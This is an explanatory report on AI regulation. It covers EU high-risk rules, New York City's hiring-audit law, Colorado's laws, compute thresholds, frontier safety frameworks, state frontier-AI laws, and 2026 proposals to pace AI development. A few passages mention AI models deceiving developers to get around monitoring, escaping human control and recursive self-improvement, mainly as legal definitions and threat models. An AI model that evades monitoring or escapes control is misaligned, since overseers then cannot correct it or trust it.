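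The fine for breaking the high-risk rules can be up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the supermarket chain had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million. For small companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

The provider of a hiring tool does the conformity assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that outside assessors currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A provider that tests its program badly could therefore declare the program compliant, and a regulator might not find out until somebody complained.

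Testing for bias also requires sensitive data. A company can't compare how a program ranks people of different ethnic origins without knowing or estimating their origins, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of that information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to deployers, so the supermarket chain could test the program on its own applicants. The chain may do so only if other data will not work, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

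### The postponement

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to National Law Review, Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the regulated products include medical devices.

The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers. Starting on time would have raised costs for companies without giving them a clear way to comply. But applicants have to wait another 16 months for protection, and the standards and authorities may still not be ready by then.

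Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the high-risk rules themselves demand too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels had only gained time. Someone who thinks the rules are too weak could also agree that Brussels had only gained time, since postponing a duty doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

The transition also favors older products. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a program before the deadline can keep selling that program afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that apply to an identical tool first sold a month later. This probably matters more for software that companies leave unchanged for years than for software that changes every few weeks, but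 it gives providers a reason to avoid changing the design.

### A model with no particular purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most of the AI systems it considered were built for specific tasks. The proposal's high-risk rules depended on a system's intended purpose. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had already released.

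Such a model fitted the proposal badly. If its provider described the purpose as "producing text", the model might match none of the listed uses and fall outside the high-risk rules. If regulators counted everything a customer might do with it, the provider would have to assess the model for every listed use, including hiring, marking exams and judging asylum claims, in workplaces and courts it knew nothing about. If the duties instead fell on whichever company turned the model into a hiring tool, that company would know the use but would have to document training data it had never seen.

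The final Act kept the high-risk uses and added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose must also take on the provider's duties for that use. This rule works reasonably well for the company in Lyon, which would know it was selling a hiring tool even if it built the program on someone else's model.

The Act works less well when a bakery owner pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The owner may have unknowingly become a provider under the Act, who must write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. A regulator would be very unlikely to notice, because nobody advertised, bought or registered a hiring tool. The chatbot's developer could forbid this use in its terms of service, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

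Supervision is also divided. Under the amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company or group of companies developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other providers and most deployers. The AI Office would usually supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a nearly identical tool from the company in Lyon.

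The amendment bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

This approach suits images because an inspector can ask the program for a forbidden picture and see whether it produces one. It would be harder to apply to hiring, because a single list of five applicants doesn't show whether the program discriminates. The inspector would need hundreds of lists to find out.

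### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, a use-based rule for hiring software, has been in force since July 2023, so researchers have been able to see how such a rule works in practice. It requires employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

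The audits report impact ratios. If a program advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8, which is the four-fifths threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, although it might then face a lawsuit under federal discrimination law.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a test of what job seekers could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers had chosen the employers at random from a longer list, mainly of companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

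| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, to avoid breaking the law.

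Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, which the city defines narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent could fall outside the law, but would be covered if it reversed the percentages. Outsiders can't see those percentages, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

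The audits that employers posted looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This would be rational for an employer with bad results, because the researchers calculated that it could owe at most about $547,500 a year under Local Law 144, while publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

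Cornell graduates mostly apply for professional jobs, so employers of warehouse or restaurant workers might behave differently. But a wider search a year later also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports by early November 2024, in a city with millions of jobs.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints and did little to find violations itself. Applicants can complain only if they know an employer used the software, and they may not know if the employer failed to give them the required notice.

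New York State's comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors tested how the city handled complaints about hiring software by calling its helpline, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

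The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their software. It has since gained money and staff, and in November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement across all the department's work. More inspectors could solve the problem of unanswered complaints, but the narrow definition would still let many employers decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

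### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law covering AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other services, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, the state repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

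Colorado's old law required companies that used AI to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one mainly requires them to give people information, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* explains. For example, a Denver hospital that uses a program to help choose nurses will have to tell applicants about it. If the hospital rejects an applicant, it will have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the program played. The applicant can ask to see and correct the personal data involved, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The state attorney general will enforce these rights, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

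This would help a nurse whom the program rejected because it misread the date on her license. It would do less about discrimination, because a woman could learn how the program had treated her application without learning that it rejected women twice as often as men. New York's law has the opposite weakness, since it requires employers to publish rates for whole groups but not to explain a rejection to the person rejected.

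Colorado's definition may also cause arguments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes obvious cases such as calculators and spell-checkers, but also some tools that a person uses only to summarize or organize information for human review. An employer might argue that a program that sorts applications into folders is only organizing them. Applicants would disagree if nobody opened the folder they were in, since the program would in effect have rejected them.

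The attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules. Discrimination by software is often unintentional, so focusing on intentional violations could miss much of it.

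The rules on automated decisions under California's privacy law start on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the two states have very different thresholds for which companies and systems they cover. An employer with offices in Denver, Los Angeles and New York could therefore have three sets of duties for one program.

### Harm that is hard to trace

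Regulators can't inspect every AI system, so they often depend on incident reports. The public AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The increase could reflect more harm, more people using AI, or more news coverage. A fake video and a welfare program that wrongly accuses thousands of people can each count as one incident. The database may also miss harms that nobody notices, such as hiring software rejecting good applicants.

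Even when someone finds a harm, it can be hard to say who caused it. One company may train a language model, a second may adapt it to read CVs, a third may add it to a recruitment website, and an employer may choose the settings. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) examines this problem in hiring. New York's law places its duties on the employer, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. This can make an employer responsible for a fault that only its supplier can investigate, because, as *Null Compliance* points out, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the training data or the inner workings of the program.

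Some harms arise only when several firms use the same system. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same program with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer could still have perfect impact ratios, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

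## Since 2020: rules for capabilities still to come

ProPublica could test COMPAS because courts had already used it to score thousands of people. There is no such record of AI systems permanently escaping human control, and nobody wants to wait for the first case. Rules for capabilities that AI systems don't have yet, or have only just gained, must therefore work without much evidence of past harm.

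Lawmakers also can't be sure when these capabilities will arrive, or whether they will. In 2021 a city council could see that employers were already using hiring software, but it couldn't know whether AI would be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2025, in 2045 or never. A court can order an employer to compensate an applicant, but some of the damage from future capabilities, such as the spread of a virus, could be irreversible.

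Frontier models are in one respect easier to regulate than hiring software, which thousands of employers use. Only a small number of companies can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator can deal with each company directly before a model reaches the public.

### Acting early or waiting

The Cambridge essay on the next 5 to 15 years relied on the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, who taught at Aston University in Britain. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from unpaved roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to towns and the air, they had already rebuilt the towns around cars. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasting and preferring decisions that are easy to correct later.

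Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may adopt a rule that turns out to be useless, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Their report is meant to inform policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations.

Legislatures are also slow. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He pointed out that AI could hardly program at all four years earlier and was now doing most of the programming at the leading developers.

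A simple calculation shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost companies $10 billion over three years. It can adopt the rule now or wait three years for better evidence. There is a chance, p, that new models are dangerous. If they are, they will cause damage D during those three years, and the rule would prevent half of it. Acting now is worthwhile if:

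p × 0.5 × D > $10 billion

The table uses a p of 10 percent, except in the last column, which gives the value of p at which the two choices cost the same.

| Damage if the models are dangerous | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, mostly repairable | $10 billion + $2 billion = $12 billion | $4 billion | 50% |
| $1,000 billion, mostly permanent | $10 billion + $50 billion = $60 billion | $100 billion | 2% |

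Two officials who agree that there is a 10 percent chance of danger could still make opposite choices if they disagree about how much damage the models could do before the government could respond. If the first accident would be small and serve as a warning, waiting is better unless the danger is more likely than not. Even a 2 percent chance justifies the rule if the first accident could be enormous.

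The result also depends on how well the rule works. If it prevented only 5 percent of the damage, the break-even chance in the second row would rise from 2 to 20 percent, and waiting would be the better choice if the chance were 10 percent. The calculation also assumes the government can drop the rule later, but in practice a bad rule may gain defenders, such as companies that already comply and don't want new competitors.

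A cheaper rule is easier to justify. Suppose that requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents costs $200 million and prevents 5 percent of the damage by helping the government respond sooner. Then the break-even chance is 10 percent when the damage is repairable and 0.4 percent when it isn't. Such a rule also produces some of the missing evidence. These are good reasons to start with transparency, as legislatures did. Amodei gives a similar reason, that detailed rules were hard to design before AI's effects were visible.

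### Estimating training compute

A capability-based rule needs a trigger, and the usual one is training compute. For a language model, developers can estimate it from two numbers:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

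Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A smaller version with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both.

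DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows the weakness of this trigger. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula uses the smaller number. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that its model beat Meta's on most tests. A rule based only on compute would presume that Meta's model was among the most capable, but would make no such presumption about DeepSeek's.

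The formula also leaves out later refinement and longer computation while a model is answering, so over time more capable models stay below a fixed threshold. The same threshold can still cover models that are no longer near the frontier, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Some dangerous systems will never come close to these thresholds. Biological AI tools, which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins, are usually much smaller than language models. According to Bengio and colleagues, 23 percent of the highest-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

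Lawmakers have partly allowed for these problems. The European Commission can classify a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. Compute is still useful for deciding which models officials should examine first, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

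### Tests, frameworks, incident reports and audits

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, researchers can give a laboratory-planning task to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare their results. They can't test the final step, because that would mean making the weapon, so they have to judge how well success at the safe steps predicts success at the rest.

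A clear failure by the model is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed, because someone else may later find a better prompt or give the model better software tools. The difference between Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses shows how much such changes can matter.

The developer then has to decide what to do about the results. Anthropic published the first company framework for this in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. These frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests suggest a model could help beginners make a biological weapon, the company must add particular safeguards before releasing it. An expert quoted by AAP, the Australian news agency, welcomed this approach but said that risk management frameworks were "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

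The commitments have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several major developers released models with stronger safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to make biological weapons. Frameworks for future risks are supposed to make companies act in this way, before there is proof of danger.

California began requiring the largest developers by law to publish such a framework and follow it. But it didn't set a maximum acceptable risk, so a company could comply by writing a lenient framework and following it. New York City's hiring law has the same gap.

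Incident reports are supposed to reveal what the tests missed, but their usefulness depends on how an incident is defined, and California's definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have counted under either rule, although it is the kind of early warning a government would want.

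The last step is an audit, in which outsiders check whether the company did what it said it would. Most of these laws don't require an audit, or they give the company much of the say over who does it. A regulator can quickly read a published framework, but checking whether engineers followed it requires access to their records and tests, and preferably to the engineers.

### From a federal order to state laws

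Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first national compute threshold in the United States. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. This covered some biological tools too small to reach the general threshold.

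President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Neither applying the order to developers nor revoking it required Congress's approval. The 10²⁶ threshold survived in state laws.

The table compares the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models with the California and New York laws. The EU's duties are separate from its postponed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

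| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million |
| What counts as catastrophic | No number. Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Much the same as California |
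| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code interprets as 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

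Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the same few companies operate in every state, an audit for Illinois will probably examine practices that also affect people in California and New York.

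The EU's definition is much broader than the American ones. A model that worsened discrimination across a continent could pose a systemic risk under the EU's definition. It would meet California's test only if people died, suffered serious injuries or lost property worth a billion dollars, and only if this happened in certain ways, such as through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The EU's rule for the most capable models therefore covers some near-term concerns, while the American laws deal almost entirely with catastrophes.

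The fines differ even more. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in Europe. A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost a company far more than that fine, whether or not the state is willing to enforce its law.

The revenue thresholds protect small companies from paperwork. They are also based on the assumption that only rich companies can build dangerous models, which becomes less safe if methods like DeepSeek's keep making models cheaper to build.

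These American laws require companies to plan, disclose and report, but none gives officials a general power to stop a company from training a model. In 2026 some of the companies proposed going further.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them had signed by the autumn. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. A person could support developing these tools without thinking it was time to use them.

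Amodei took that further step in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30 he followed this with a proposal for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based it on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. California's law concentrates more on models that companies release.
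- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The government could block the training or release of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

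The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a better one. AI already helps write the code for its successors. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If each new model speeds up work on the next, holding it back slows the cycle and gives researchers time to examine the model.

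Anthropic also announced voluntary steps. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, though it can use the model for safety research immediately. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of the dozens already moved. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary.

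Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

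These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But the difference between six weeks and three days makes sense, because a company that postpones one training run can keep doing experiments. When the run begins, the company may use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland was considering its effect on when dangerous AI would arrive. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic is giving up a substantial part of its lead for very little extra time, and that is a strong argument for a rule that applies to every company.

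Lifland and Amodei disagree more seriously about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that (Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months), so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. A domestic law might be enough if safety needs only a few more months of work, but it could not provide ten years without giving up the American lead.

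Other critics distrust the source of the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He was particularly skeptical about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors have the government and the threat of heavy fines behind them. He also argued that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's engineers will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns as much as they do is probably being paid by people with an interest in the company.

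The November proposal partly answers Karpf, since it would legally require access for evaluators and let the government block models, but it doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stronger laws and that complying with a safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he objects that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race too.

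Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Some have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse". Companies could abuse an exemption by using meetings about safety to discuss prices or ways to keep out new competitors. A law that sets the same waiting period for everyone would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

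### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Passing each limit would require evidence of sufficient safeguards.

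OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Suppose a model gives the next three words in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, so the model's perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, it did as well as someone choosing at random among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity, so companies would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a set perplexity.

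Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better methods as well as more chips. DeepSeek's efficient training would improve its score even though it used little compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, who made a similar point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

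Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training in which models practice tasks such as coding and get rewards for success. He also thinks a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. For example, a company at the limit could deliberately make its model bad at predicting some useless kind of text, which would worsen its score without making it less capable.

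Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index that combines many capability tests rose 52 percent as fast as for the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve their initial training would spend more on the rest of development.

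OpenAI also didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its present legal force, although OpenAI did want to base the first limit on people's ability to keep monitoring the models. The proposal has already had one practical benefit. OpenAI published its perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's, so outsiders can now compare progress that both companies had kept secret.

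### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think restricting who may build advanced AI is the wrong approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the Internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, because companies must first turn new methods into reliable products, and people and organizations must then change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took about 40 years.

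If they are right, society will have time to notice most problems and respond. They also argue that much of the danger depends on circumstances a model's developer cannot see. A model asked to write a polite email about an overdue invoice can't tell whether the invoice is real. The recipient's email filter and bank are better placed to stop a fraud, so governments should strengthen those defenses.

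"AI as Normal Technology" argues against policies that limit access to powerful AI, such as licensing developers and banning the release of model weights. It calls these policies "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear weapons policy. According to the paper, enforcement would become more and more intrusive because the knowledge needed to build models spreads easily and costs keep falling. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies. And if everyone depended on the same two or three models, a single flaw could affect hospitals, banks and governments at the same time, much as employers who all use one hiring program could all reject the same applicant.

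They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can survive a cyberattack whether an AI system or a person carried it out. Governments could also fund defenses against pandemics, hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Most of this follows Collingridge's advice, because a government can easily change these policies if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

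The argument about falling costs is persuasive over the long term. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier. If better methods halved the compute needed for the same capability every year, matching that model four years later would cost less than $9 million. A license could keep that capability away from small groups for a few years, but not permanently. Supporters of restrictions can reply that the delay is valuable if governments use it to build defenses, which would make nonproliferation a way to gain time for resilience.

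Resilience also works badly when an attack spreads faster than the defense. Even the fastest vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute, and an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection would help, but somebody has to pay for them before the first outbreak. Resilience is the better policy in the earlier calculation when the first accident is repairable, but it is much less reassuring if the damage can't be undone.

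Members of the AI Futures Project made a different objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent an AI company from using AI to speed up its own research. Such a company controls its computers, employs experts in the technology and needs nobody's permission to change how it works, so most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be much shorter there than in the rest of the economy. The employees' statement of July 2026 strengthens this objection because it describes automated AI research as something the leading companies think they may soon achieve.

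Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI research will speed up and still doubt that the results would transform the world quickly. Better models have to be tested on real patients, customers and machines, which takes time. The rapid progress of 2026 was mostly in what models can do, so it doesn't refute their argument, which is about how long people take to adopt them.

The two sides also agree on more policies than their titles suggest. California's law, for example, does not limit who may build a frontier model, and its incident reports and whistleblower protections are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They disagree with Amodei about waiting periods and the power to block models. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project, including Lifland, that AI should not control critical systems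 and that companies should be more transparent. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

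## Since 2023: why policy attention shifted

In 2016 the White House's advisers thought worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration about the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models. By February 2025 several of those countries preferred to talk about growth and national security, and in September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. A good explanation of policy attention has to account for all of these changes, including those in opposite directions.

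### The open letters and the Bletchley summit

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, but no leading company stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

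Governments responded within months. In July seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also covered problems at work, including "undue worker surveillance".

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models. The government said the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

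### The turn to growth and security

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

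Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help make chemical or biological weapons. The institute therefore dropped a near-term concern, bias, although its new name looked like a retreat from long-term ones. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

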